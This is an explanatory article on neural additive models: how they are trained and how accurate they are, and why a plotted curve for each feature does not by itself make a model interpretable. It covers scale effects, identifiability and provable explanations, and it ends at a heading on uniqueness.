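# Neural additive models and interpretability: why a separate plot for each feature does not guarantee an understandable effect

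## What a neural additive model is and how it is trained

A neural additive model (NAM) is a machine-learning model that makes a prediction by adding up the outputs of small neural networks, each of which receives a single feature. For example, one network receives only a patient's age and another only the heart rate. Researchers designed NAMs for tabular data, which has one row per case and one column per feature. Typical uses are in medicine, credit and criminal justice, where people want to know how a model arrives at its output. In a NAM, each feature's contribution depends on only one number, so a curve shows it completely. An ordinary neural network mixes the features from its first layer onwards, and people can't plot the resulting function once it has more than two or three inputs.

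Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues introduced the model in *Neural Additive Models* (2020) and called it inherently interpretable on these grounds. Whether a reader can understand the model from a set of plots depends largely on how the curves are produced.

### The additive formula

NAMs belong to an older family, the generalized additive models (GAMs). A model of this family takes a constant and adds one term for each of its $K$ features:

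$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = \beta + \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x_k).$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[y]$ is the expected outcome for a case with features $x_1, \dots, x_K$, and $\beta$ is a constant. Each shape function $f_k$ depends on one feature, and its plot is the curve for that feature. The link function $g$ is a fixed function that converts the expected outcome to the scale of the sum. For a numerical outcome such as a house price, $g$ usually leaves the expected outcome unchanged. For a yes/no outcome, $g$ is usually the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of a yes. The log-odds maps probabilities between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line, so any sum corresponds to a valid probability. Linear and logistic regression are the special cases in which every shape function is a straight line.

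Take an invented model for the risk of dying in hospital, with three features: age, heart rate and a score for alertness. Suppose $\beta = -2.0$, and a patient is 82 years old, has a heart rate of 110 and is fairly alert. Reading the three curves at those values gives, say, $+0.9$, $+0.4$ and $-0.5$. The sum is

$$-2.0 + 0.9 + 0.4 - 0.5 = -1.2,$$

and undoing the log-odds gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{1.2})$, or about 23 percent. If the heart rate were 75 and its curve stood at $-0.2$ there, the sum would be $-1.8$ and the risk 14 percent.

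If the patient is instead a 40-year-old whose age contributes $-1.1$, and all other features stay the same, the same change in heart rate still lowers the sum by 0.6, from $-3.2$ to $-3.8$, but the risk falls only from 3.9 to 2.2 percent. The contributions add up on the scale of the link function, so a given change in heart rate shifts the sum equally for every patient. The resulting change in risk depends on the patient's other features, which is why the older patient's risk drops by nine percentage points and the younger one's by less than two.

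### From splines to boosted trees

In *Generalized Additive Models* (1986), Hastie and Tibshirani replaced the straight lines of regression with smooth functions whose shape they did not specify in advance. They estimated these functions with a scatterplot smoother, a procedure that draws a curve through scattered data points. Cubic splines, which are smooth curves made by joining pieces of cubic polynomials, became a standard choice of smoother.

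The difficulty lies in fitting several curves at once. It would be easy to fit each feature to the outcome separately and add up the results, but features overlap. If large houses have both many rooms and many bedrooms, the separate curve for rooms and the separate curve for bedrooms each take credit for size, and the sum counts it twice. The classical remedy is an algorithm by the name of backfitting. For a numerical outcome it works like this:

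1. Set $\beta$ to the average outcome and every shape function to zero.
2. Pick a feature $j$ and compute for each case the partial residual, $y - \beta - \sum_{k \neq j} f_k(x_k)$, which is the part of the outcome that the other features leave unexplained.
3. Smooth these residuals against $x_j$. The result, shifted to average zero, is the new $f_j$.
4. Move to the next feature, and keep going round until the curves stop changing.

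In *Linear Smoothers and Additive Models*, Buja, Hastie and Tibshirani (1989) identified this loop as a standard iterative method for solving systems of linear equations and proved that it converges for a class of smoothers that includes cubic splines.

A recent experiment shows how much the loop matters. In *The Quadrilateral Loss*, Di Cecco (2026) trained separate one-feature networks on California Housing, a standard dataset for predicting house values in about 20,000 districts, and combined them with linear weights. The mean squared error was 0.499, hardly better than linear regression. Backfitting with the same kind of network reduced the error to 0.380.

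Splines, however, smooth over genuine jumps. Medical risk, for example, can change abruptly at the level where doctors begin a treatment. Around 2012 researchers began to build the shape functions from decision trees instead. They found that boosting with small bagged trees, one feature at a time, generally performed better, as Rudin and colleagues (2021) summarise in *Interpretable Machine Learning*. Boosting means that each new tree corrects some of the error left by the earlier trees, and bagging means averaging over trees trained on resampled versions of the data. A tree that splits only on age is a step function of age, and so is a sum of a thousand such trees, with finer steps. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is the best-known model of this type and was the leading one when NAMs appeared. It visits the features in rotation and makes a very small update each time, so that the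 order of the visits hardly matters. It can also add terms for pairs of features.

### One network per feature

A NAM keeps the additive formula and makes every $f_k$ a neural network with one input and one output. A forerunner from the 1990s, the generalized additive neural network, had one to five hidden units per feature, and a person had to inspect residual plots to decide where to add another. Agarwal and colleagues used far larger networks and trained them entirely by gradient descent. Their first design has three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units, or about 6,400 parameters per feature. The second has one hidden layer of 1,024 units of a special kind.

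All the networks train together. For each case in a batch, every network computes its contribution, the model adds the contributions to $\beta$, and a loss function compares the result with the actual outcome. With squared error, the gradient for the parameters $\theta_k$ of network $k$ is

$$2\,(\hat{y} - y)\,\frac{\partial f_k(x_k)}{\partial \theta_k},$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the prediction of the whole model. The second factor involves feature $k$ alone, while the first is the common error, the same for all the networks. So although no network receives another's input, each one adjusts to what the others have already explained, much as in backfitting. The curve for a feature therefore belongs to the particular set of features that the model includes. Remove one column from the data, retrain, and the other curves may change.

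The special units answer the same problem with jumps that had led from splines to trees. A standard hidden unit computes $\max(0, wx + b)$, which engineers call a ReLU. To produce a steep step it needs a very large weight $w$, and gradient descent in practice has trouble getting there. Agarwal and colleagues showed this with a deliberately unruly dataset. They placed 100 evenly spaced points between $-1$ and $1$, drew for each a random probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and generated 100 yes/no labels per point from that probability. The right curve for these data is pure zigzag. After 10,000 passes through the data, ReLU networks with ample capacity had still learned a fairly smooth function. (The trouble disappeared when each training step used all the data at once, so it concerns the training and not what the network can represent.)

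Their replacement is the exp-centered unit, or ExU:

$$h(x) = f\big(e^{w}(x - b)\big).$$

The function $f$ is a ReLU with a cap, usually at 1. The weight enters through an exponential, so a modest $w$ gives a steep slope. At $w = 4$, the slope is about 55, and the unit's output climbs from 0 to 1 over an interval of width $e^{-4} \approx 0.018$. The output is flat outside that interval, so the network can add a step in one place without changing the curve's shape elsewhere. Networks of ExUs fit the zigzag much better.

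That tests the ability to overfit, as the paper acknowledges. Most real curves are smooth with a few jumps, so ExUs need regularization. They are also less central to NAMs than their prominence in the paper suggests. Only the tuned models for intensive-care mortality and card fraud used ExUs, while those for California Housing and credit scores used ordinary ReLUs. On the mortality data, ExUs and ReLUs gave nearly the same accuracy but visibly different curves.

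The restraint comes from four devices. Dropout switches off random hidden units during training, which forces the network not to lean on any single one of them and smooths the result. Weight decay penalises large parameters. The other two act on whole curves. The output penalty adds

$$\lambda_1 \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x_k)^2$$

to the loss for each case, so that a contribution stays near zero unless the data speak for it. Feature dropout removes entire feature networks at random, and its purpose is to spread the contribution over correlated features instead of letting it settle on one by chance. It saw little use: the tuning procedure set feature dropout to zero on four of the paper's five real datasets, and to 0.05 on the remaining one.

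### From trained networks to plots

Training the model again from different random starting weights gives somewhat different curves. Agarwal and colleagues therefore train an ensemble, with 20 models for the accuracy tests and 100 for many of the plots, and average the predictions. The result is still an additive model, because each feature's curve is the average of the ensemble's curves for that feature.

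The next step is to centre each shape function by subtracting its average over the training data and adding that average to $\beta$. Without this step, the height of each curve would be arbitrary. After centring, a positive value means that the feature raises the prediction compared with its average effect, and a negative value means that it lowers it.

The standard plot shows the feature on the horizontal axis and its contribution on the vertical axis. Each member of the ensemble appears as a thin, semi-transparent blue line. The lines merge into a dark band where the members agree and spread out where they disagree. Pink bars in the background show how much training data lies in each range, with paler bars meaning less data. The lines tend to spread out where the bars are pale, because a handful of cases does little to constrain the networks.

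For a single prediction, the curves work as lookup tables. In the paper's credit-score example, one applicant has credit accounts with an average age of 235 months and uses none of the available revolving credit, and these two features contribute most to a high predicted score. Another applicant's predicted score is low, mainly because they have 57 credit agreements and still owe 68 percent of the original amount on instalment loans.

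People also want a ranking of the features. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, write down the usual measure, which they take from the original NAM work. The importance of feature $k$ is the mean absolute deviation of its shape function from its average:

$$I_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big|f_k(x_{j,k}) - \overline{f_k}\big|,$$

where $j$ runs over the $N$ training cases. Because the measure averages over cases, rare features fare badly under it. Imagine a diagnosis that one patient in a hundred has and that adds 2.0 to the log-odds. After centring, the curve stands at $+1.98$ for those patients and at $-0.02$ for all the others, and the importance comes to about 0.04. A feature that moves half of the patients up by 0.1 and the other half down by 0.1 scores 0.1, more than twice as much. For the one patient in a hundred, the ranking has things the wrong way round.

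### What additivity costs in accuracy

The original experiments compared NAMs with simpler models and unrestricted ones. A lower root mean squared error (RMSE) is better. AUC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, and a perfect score is 1.

| Model | ICU mortality (AUC) | Card fraud (AUC) | California Housing (RMSE) | Credit score (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic or linear regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.344 |
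| Single decision tree | 0.768 | 0.956 | 0.720 | 4.900 |
| NAM | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.490 |
| EBM | 0.835 | 0.976 | 0.557 | 3.512 |
| XGBoost (unrestricted boosted trees) | 0.844 | 0.981 | 0.532 | 3.345 |
| Unrestricted neural network | 0.832 | 0.978 | 0.492 | 3.324 |

NAMs and EBMs perform about equally well. Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg (2021) likewise found in *NODE-GAM* that four additive methods performed similarly across eight medium-sized datasets, and that the best method varied by dataset. The NAM performs about as well as the unrestricted network on the two classification tasks and about 5 percent worse on credit scores. On California Housing, its squared error is about 30 percent higher, because house values there depend on latitude and longitude jointly, and adding a separate curve for each cannot represent the effect of a specific location.

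These figures are several years old. In July 2026, Di Cecco repeated the comparison on six datasets, using several ways of fitting an additive model. The table gives mean squared errors on test data. The last column shows the best of the exactly additive models, which were the NAM, backfitting with neural smoothers, a single shared network read out one feature at a time, and bagged one-split trees.

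| Dataset (rows) | Unrestricted network | NAM | Best additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing (20,433) | 0.282 | 0.388 | 0.338 (trees) |
| Red wine quality (1,599) | 0.534 | 0.500 | 0.412 (trees) |
| Abalone age (4,177) | 4.74 | 5.05 | 4.41 (shared network) |
| Boston Housing (506) | 9.90 | 15.91 | 12.13 (backfitting) |
| Concrete strength (1,030) | 64.2 | 80.1 | 32.3 (trees) |
| Bike rentals (728) | 0.373 | 0.478 | 0.399 (backfitting) |

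On California Housing, the additive models again do clearly worse than the unrestricted network. On wine, abalone and concrete, at least one additive model beats the network, though the abalone difference is well within the variation between runs. On concrete, the best additive model halves the network's error. The plain NAM beats the network only on wine, and its error on concrete is two and a half times that of the trees, probably because concrete strength changes sharply at certain thresholds.

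NAMs did better than the unrestricted network on three small clinical datasets of 303 to 768 patients. On diabetes progression, the NAM's squared error was 0.284 against the network's 0.320. The other two datasets were scored by cross-entropy, a loss that penalizes confident mistakes. The NAM scored 0.485 against 0.565 on diabetes diagnosis, and 0.355 against 0.642 on heart disease. Di Cecco slightly overstates the result in writing that every additive method beat the dense network on every cohort, because the bagged trees, which are also additive, came last on diabetes progression with 0.332.

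The restriction can help because a few hundred cases are too few to support the many combinations of features that an unrestricted network can fit, so the network fits noise. Consistent with this explanation, when Di Cecco penalised interactions between features while training the same unrestricted network, its cross-entropy fell to 0.482 and 0.354 on the two diagnostic tasks, level with the NAM. The comparison network was also modest, with two hidden layers of 64 units. In one ranking from *TabArena* (2025), a running benchmark for tabular data, a tuned EBM has an Elo rating of 1236 and a tuned XGBoost 1409, which means XGBoost would win about 73 percent of pairings under the usual Elo formula. So when data are scarce, additivity often doesn't reduce accuracy and can even improve it, but it reduces accuracy more as the amount of data and the strength of the interactions increase.

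### Later variants

Much of the research since then has focused on making NAMs more efficient or recovering the lost accuracy. In *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022), Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan use one network to compute around 100 basis functions shared by all features. Each feature's curve is a weighted sum of these functions, $f_i(x_i) = \sum_k a_{ik} h_k(x_i)$, so an extra feature adds about 100 parameters instead of 6,400.

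*Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to select features during training. Each shape function starts with a weighted mixture of all the features as its input, and training gradually narrows the mixture to a single feature. The same method selects pairs of features for two-input networks, whose outputs can be plotted as heat maps. On a dataset with 4,296 features, a full NAM classified 77.1 percent of cases correctly, a version with 500 selected features 78.0 percent, and one with 500 features and 500 pairs 80.1 percent. XGBoost reached 82.0 percent. The version with pairs still leaves a reader with 500 curves and 500 heat maps to examine.

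Choosing the terms gets harder when more than two features may act together, because 700 features already make about 245,000 pairs. *SCAN* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) avoids listing the candidates. Each of its building blocks combines several one-feature functions, and training pushes the weights towards zero for all but a few features. After training, the model sorts the blocks by the features they still use. On California Housing, SCAN has an RMSE of 0.471, against 0.473 for an EBM and 0.452 for XGBoost. Its advantage over the EBM is much larger on Madelon, an artificial dataset with 500 features of which only a few are jointly relevant, where the AUC is 0.895 for SCAN and 0.818 for the EBM. *Neural Additive Experts* (2026) instead lets the model depart from the additive form and uses a penalty to control how far.

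All of these models gain flexibility. *BAM* (2026) instead restricts each function to a compact formula of two features, on the grounds that the free-form curves of NAMs and their successors can be difficult to interpret on their own.

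## The argument that additive models are interpretable, and what "interpretable" can mean

Papers on NAMs usually argue for interpretability in a sentence or two. Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. The prediction is a sum of functions of one feature each.
2. The plots of these functions therefore describe the computation exactly.
3. Each plot therefore shows the effect of its feature.
4. A person who sees the plots understands these effects.
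5. The model therefore suits high-stakes use.

Agarwal and colleagues call the plots of a neural additive model "not just an explanation but an exact description" of how the model computes a prediction. They add that a feature's impact does not rely on the other features, and that a decision-maker can easily interpret the model and understand exactly how it decides. Their example of a high-stakes use is predicting deaths in hospital. The additive formula does guarantee an exact description of the computation, but it is not enough to establish what effect a feature has or that a person will understand that effect.

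### Exact curves and approximate explanations

The main alternative to a transparent model is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces for a trained black box. LIME, for instance, fits a small linear model to the black box's predictions around one case. SHAP divides a prediction among the features, and computes each feature's share by averaging what it adds to different subsets of the others.

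*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case against explaining black-box models after training. An explanation that matched the black box everywhere would be a transparent model and would make the black box unnecessary. A simpler explanation must therefore disagree with the black box on some inputs. If the two agree in 90 percent of cases, a user can't tell whether a given case is among the other 10 percent.

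An explanation can also match a model's predictions while relying on different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not use race at all, since age and criminal history correlate with race and could produce the same result.

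A transparent model avoids this guesswork. It also lets people see what it leaves out, so a judge could notice that the formula ignores the seriousness of the current charge and allow for that. Transparency also helps people find errors in the data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset, whereas interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements.

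Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) measured how much post-hoc explainers miss. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, they trained an EBM with some pairwise terms to identify people who had had a heart attack, using 442,067 responses to a US health survey. They could compute this model's feature importances exactly, so they could score the explainers against the correct answer. With 500 samples, a sampling version of SHAP ranked the features nearly correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.87. LIME stayed at about 0.63 however many samples it used, and its ten most important features included only about six of the true ten. The EBM's AUC was 0.843, against 0.844 for the best of nine alternatives. The study expresses the promise of additive models well when it concludes that stakes high enough to justify explanation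 also justify models "whose explanations are identities rather than estimates".

These results favour additive models over black boxes with post hoc explanations. But they concern how a model works, which Rudin distinguishes from how the world works. Rudin also treats interpretability as specific to each domain, and additivity as one of several constraints that can provide it.

### Three readings of a curve

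In the invented hospital model of the previous section, the curve for heart rate stands at $+0.4$ for a rate of 110 and at $-0.2$ for a rate of 75. A reader can understand the difference of 0.6 in three ways:

- **A term in a computation.** If someone replaces 110 with 75 in the patient's record, the model's sum falls by 0.6.
- **An association, adjusted for the other features.** Among patients of the same age and alertness, those with the faster heart rate died more often.
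- **The result of changing the feature.** A drug that slowed the patient's heart to 75 would lower the risk of death.

The phrase "exact description" applies only to the term in the model's computation. The adjusted association holds only if the additive form suits the data and the data are sufficient to distinguish these curves from others. The claim about the drug requires causal knowledge, which fitting a prediction model does not provide.

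Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives an example of how far apart the readings can be. The association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the features include such things as old age. Invented numbers for 2,000 people show how this happens:

| | Flu among the vaccinated | Flu among the unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Older people | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
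| Younger people | 2 of 200 (1%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
| Everyone | 82 of 1,000 (8.2%) | 56 of 1,000 (5.6%) |

A model that uses only vaccination status predicts log-odds of flu 0.41 higher for vaccinated people than for unvaccinated people. If age is added as a feature, the model predicts log-odds about 0.8 lower for vaccinated people. Older people catch flu more often and also get vaccinated more often, so without an age feature the vaccination term includes the effect of age. Each model's plots show exactly what that model computes, but a reader who takes them for the effect of vaccination would draw opposite conclusions from the two models.

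Information about a feature can affect an additive model's predictions through other features' curves as well as its own. At a single screening threshold, Bin Tareaf and colleagues' EBM detected 89.0 percent of men's heart attacks and 75.4 percent of women's. Because the model consists of its shape functions, the researchers could edit it directly, and they deleted every term that involved sex. Averaged over repeated runs, the gap in detection rates fell from 12.8 to 4.3 percentage points. The remaining gap persisted because other features differ between men and women and so carry information about sex.

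A model's input can change without a corresponding change in the world. In credit scoring, for example, Lipton notes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before. Their score rises, as the curve predicts, but their ability to repay does not improve.

A curve can still be a good starting point for a causal claim. Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2026), in *SeqMaestro*, treat transparent models as hypotheses about biology. In one case they studied where RNA polymerase II, the enzyme that copies genes into RNA, pauses along the DNA. In an additive model that received only the base at each position, guanine just before a site favoured a pause. To support a causal reading, they cite a separate experiment in which inserting a stretch without guanine near the start of one gene abolished the pausing. Reversing the stretch, which put guanine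 back into the RNA, restored it.

### Effects depend on the output scale

Agarwal and colleagues state that a feature's impact does not rely on the other features. This is true of the sum but not of the probability, as the example of the older and younger hospital patients showed. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but raises a probability of 0.02 only to about 0.05.

In symbols, if $p$ is the predicted probability, then

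$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_k} = p(1-p)\,f_k'(x_k).$$

The slope of the curve, $f_k'$, depends on feature $k$ alone, but $p$ depends on all of them. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at a probability of 0.50 and about 0.02 at a probability of 0.02, so the same slope matters roughly 13 times as much for the first case. Differentiating again with respect to another feature $j$ gives

$$\frac{\partial^2 p}{\partial x_j\,\partial x_k} = p(1-p)(1-2p)\,f_j'(x_j)\,f_k'(x_k),$$

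which is zero only where $p$ is exactly one half or one of the curves is flat. A model with no interactions in its log-odds therefore has interactions almost everywhere in its probabilities.

An effect has the same direction on the log-odds and probability scales. The probability rises whenever the log-odds rise, so if a curve goes up between two values, the predicted probability goes up for every case, though the size of the increase varies.

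One remedy is to print the conversion from total score to probability next to the model. Rudin shows a scoring system for the risk of rearrest within three years, in which five yes/no items each add or subtract one point. A table below the items gives the risk for each total: 50.0 percent for 1 point, 73.1 for 2, 88.1 for 3 and 95.3 for 4. A reader can see that going from 1 point to 2 adds about 23 percentage points of risk, while going from 3 to 4 adds about 7. A NAM's plots could come with a similar conversion curve, because there is only one sum to convert.

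The scale can even decide whether an interaction exists. Suppose the price of a plot of land is its area times the local price per square metre, $y = x_1 x_2$. Going from 100 to 200 square metres adds 10,000 where a square metre costs 100, and 50,000 where it costs 500. No sum of a curve for area and a curve for local price can reproduce this. But

$$\log y = \log x_1 + \log x_2$$

is exactly additive, and on this scale doubling the area has the same effect everywhere. The reverse happens too: a quantity that is a plain sum of two features stops being additive after taking logarithms. So "this model has no interactions" always needs a scale attached to it.

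In *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, Liu and Hiabu (2026) build a model by summing several stages, each of which is the difference between two products of positive one-feature functions. Each function can still be plotted, and it amplifies or dampens the rest of its product. Taking logarithms would turn a single product into a GAM. With several products added or subtracted, logarithms no longer separate the features, so a reader has to combine curves across the products to find out what a feature does. Non-additive models can therefore also be built from one-feature functions that can be plotted, and those plots don't by themselves give a feature a single effect.

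### Which kind of interpretability?

In 2026, Kishimoto and colleagues still describe NAMs as highly interpretable because each feature's contribution can be plotted. Lipton objects to such claims because "interpretable" has no agreed meaning, and he argues that anyone who uses the word should define it. He distinguishes post-hoc explanation from transparency, and divides transparency into three kinds, which a NAM achieves to quite different degrees.

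*Simulatability* means that a person can work through the whole model, from inputs to prediction, in a reasonable time. Nobody could do this with the 6,400 parameters of each feature network, but the plots replace the networks, and the task is easy with three plots and a calculator. It is not feasible with the 500 curves and 500 heat maps of the model described earlier. Lipton argues that a model's size matters more for simulatability than its type, and that a linear model with very many features can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Rudin similarly values models with few terms, because people can handle only about seven items at once.

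*Decomposability* requires an intuitive explanation for each part of the model. The argument for NAMs fits most naturally here, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) lists shape functions among the components that a person can analyse separately. But the inputs must also be meaningful. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that GAMs, like linear models and shallow trees, are interpretable only if their features are. A doctor may be unable to make sense of a curve for "the third component of the blood tests", a weighted mixture of twenty measurements, even if the curve is exact.

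*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably reaches a unique solution, and backfitting provably converges for additive models with cubic splines. NAMs have no such guarantees, and their curves vary with the random starting weights. By this standard, replacing splines with networks made additive models less transparent.

None of these properties establishes that people understand the plots, which has to be tested in experiments with human readers. Yet papers often treat being able to plot an effect as the same thing as understanding it. *Neural Additive Experts*, for example, credits the additive structure with enabling "visualization and understanding of individual feature effects". Other recent work is more cautious. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, call GAMs highly interpretable if they are simple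 enough, which usually means having few shape functions, all of them smooth. NAMs, however, were given special hidden units specifically so that they could fit curves that are not smooth. *BAM* argues that the contours EBMs and similar models learn for pairs of features can be plotted easily but are often too irregular for a practitioner to check against what is known in the field.

### What the curves leave open about a single decision

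In high-stakes settings, people often ask about one decision. A rejected applicant may want to know which facts were enough to decide the outcome. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, compute the smallest set of features that guarantees the decision. As long as these features keep their values, the decision stays the same, however the other features vary within a chosen distance $\epsilon$ of their actual values.

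Additivity makes the problem manageable. Say the model decides "yes" whenever the sum is at least zero, and each feature can move by up to $\epsilon$ independently of the others. If the sum for this applicant is $M \ge 0$, the most that feature $i$ can take away from it is

$$d_i = f_i(x_i) - \min_{|z - x_i| \le \epsilon} f_i(z).$$

A set $S$ of fixed features is sufficient exactly when the possible losses from all the others fit within the margin:

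$$\sum_{i \notin S} d_i \le M.$$

Suppose $M = 1.0$ and five features have possible losses of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.15. The three smallest losses add up to 0.65, so those features can vary freely without reversing the decision. Freeing the next one as well would bring the total to 1.25, which exceeds the margin, so the smallest sufficient set is the two features with the largest losses. A method that frees features in an arbitrary order can end up with a much larger set. If it first frees the feature with a loss of 0.9, only 0.1 of the margin is left, and it has to keep the other four features fixed.

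The plots contain this information in principle, but a reader who looks up the applicant's values will find only the height of each curve at one point, and the guarantee depends on how far the curve drops nearby. A feature that contributes $+2.0$ on a flat stretch of its curve has a possible loss of zero, so it need not appear in the explanation. A feature that contributes almost nothing may still have a large possible loss if its curve drops steeply nearby.

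The plotted curve can also miss a narrow dip, because software draws it by evaluating the network at many points and joining them up, and the dip may fall between two points. Bassan and colleagues instead use a verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's output over a whole range of inputs. For each feature network, they repeatedly halve the interval that contains the lowest value, until they can rank the features by possible loss. They then search the ranking for the point where the fixed features become sufficient, checking the whole model at each step.

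A comparison run tested how much the proofs matter by replacing each one with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. On two credit datasets, the sampled explanations contained 2.7 and 3.0 features on average, against 3.8 and 5.6 for the proven ones. They were shorter because many were wrong, and the verifier confirmed only 31 and 25 percent of them as sufficient. The procedure looks for the smallest set of features that seems to pass, so it tends to end up near the limit, where even a small error can change the result. The low percentages therefore don't mean that most NAM plots are badly inaccurate. The proven explanations took an average of 133 and 318 seconds each, against 5 and 7 for the sampled ones.

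The computational difficulty comes from using networks as shape functions. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) proves that checking whether a set of features is sufficient is easy for GAMs made of cubic splines. With continuous features, the same check is coNP-hard for NAMs and EBMs, which means that no method can be fast in every case unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. A spline's lowest point can be found by solving a quadratic equation for each piece, but even a network with one input can bend in a great many places. In practice, the feature networks are small enough for the verifier to check.

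Adding interactions makes the smallest explanation harder to find. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, proved that finding it can be as hard as for an unrestricted network, even if each term involves only a small, fixed number of features. The terms' worst cases can no longer simply be added, because terms that share a feature may not reach their worst cases together. In the paper's example, two terms share a feature. If the feature is 0, the terms equal $-2$ and $+3$, and if it is 1, they equal $+3$ and $-2$. Either term can fall to $-2$, but their sum is always $+1$. The search becomes practical again if the terms overlap little, or if the decision must hold even when each term receives its own value of the shared feature. In the second case, the explanations may be larger than necessary.

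A proven explanation describes only the model's computation. It identifies which recorded facts about an applicant were enough for the model to reach its decision, but not whether those facts make people repay loans. Someone who wants to learn about borrowers from the model needs its curves to reflect the data in a way that is consistent with other, equally good curves.

In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) argue for restraint in claiming that additive models are interpretable or suitable for "safety-critical applications". They write that the visible effect of each feature can act as a "seal of interpretability", even though several different sets of curves may fit the data about equally well. They don't dispute that the plots describe the fitted model, but they think the value of that description depends on the task. Predictable behavior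 may be enough for automating a decision, but they consider it unsafe to rely on one fitted model to learn about the data, because different features may matter in another model with the same accuracy.

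## When the curves are unique: constants, centring and the data's support

Different sets of curves may fit the same data because the data are limited, or because no amount of data could distinguish them. Identifiability concerns the second problem. A part of a model is identifiable if it is the same in every model of that class that makes the same predictions on the data distribution.

The weights of a NAM are never identifiable. In a ReLU network, doubling a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. So does swapping two units of a layer along with their connections, and the units of a feature network with layers of 64, 64 and 32 units can be ordered within their layers in more than $10^{213}$ ways. These changes don't affect the plots, which show only the function the network computes. Agarwal and colleagues accordingly see no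 need to inspect the individual networks in their multitask models, where each curve is a weighted sum of several networks.

Non-unique weights matter to anyone who wants to interpret or test the parameters themselves. In *Structural Neural Additive Models*, Luber, Thielmann and Säfken (2023) replace the feature networks with splines, which need a few hundred parameters where a NAM may have hundreds of thousands. Each coefficient scales one local piece of a curve, so standard statistical methods can supply confidence bands and hypothesis tests. For a NAM, the question is whether the shape functions are unique even though the weights are not.

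### Moving a constant from one curve to another

As they stand, the shape functions aren't unique either. For any number $\Delta$,

$$f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) = \big(f_1(x_1) + \Delta\big) + \big(f_2(x_2) - \Delta\big).$$

In the invented hospital model, the 82-year-old's age contributes $+0.9$ and the heart rate $+0.4$. If we add 3 to the whole age curve and subtract 3 from the heart-rate curve, the contributions become $+3.9$ and $-2.6$. Every patient's predicted risk stays the same, but the new plots seem to show that a heart rate of 110 protects people.

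Each curve can also exchange a constant with $\beta$, so a model with $K$ features has $K$ arbitrary numbers in it. The centring that precedes plotting removes them, because it requires, for every feature,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_k(x_{i,k}) = 0.$$

If $f_k$ meets this condition, then $f_k + c$ has an average of $c$ and meets it only when $c = 0$. The constant $\beta$ then equals the sum's average over the training data. Centring moves each whole curve up or down, so the difference in height between any two points on a curve stays the same.

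### What the zero line means

The height of a centred curve depends on who is in the training data. Suppose that at two hospitals, the log-odds of dying are $-5 + 0.04 \times \text{age}$ for a patient whose other features contribute zero, and that the hospitals' patients differ only in age.

| | Hospital A (average age 40) | Hospital B (average age 70) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant $\beta$ | −3.4 | −2.2 |
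| Age curve at 50 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| Age curve at 60 | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| Rise from 50 to 60 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Sum at 50 | −3.0 | −3.0 |

Being 50 raises the risk on hospital A's plot and lowers it on hospital B's, yet both models predict a risk of 4.7 percent for this patient. Both plots are correct, because each shows the effect of being 50 relative to the average patient at its own hospital. The rise from 50 to 60 is the same on both plots, so a reader can safely compare two ages, but whether a curve is above or below zero depends partly on the hospital's patients.

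Researchers run into this problem when they combine studies. The standard R package for GAMs centres each curve on the data used to fit it. *Meta-Analysis of Generalized Additive Models in Neuroimaging Studies* (2020) therefore adds each cohort's constant back to its curve before combining the curves. In the example, $-3.4 + 0.4$ and $-2.2 - 0.8$ both equal $-3.0$ because the other features have the same average contribution at both hospitals. If hospital B's patients were also less alert, its constant would include that effect too, and the sums would no longer match. Researchers can instead make every cohort's curve pass through zero at one agreed value, such as age 50, though this can widen the confidence bands.

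*Laplace approximation for fast Bayesian inference in generalized additive models* (2020) centres each curve over evenly spaced values of the feature instead of over the patients. If hospital B's patients range in age from 20 to 100, the midpoint is 60, and this convention puts the age curve at $-0.4$ at age 50 instead of $-0.8$, with the same patients and the same predictions.

For yes/no outcomes, the zero line corresponds to an average of log-odds, which generally isn't the log-odds of the overall rate. Zero therefore generally doesn't mark the baseline probability of the outcome, although Agarwal and colleagues describe a positive contribution as raising the probability above that baseline. If half of the patients have a 1 percent risk of death and half have a 50 percent risk, the average log-odds are about $-2.3$, which corresponds to a risk of 9 percent. The overall death rate is 25.5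 percent.

### Uniqueness when every combination occurs

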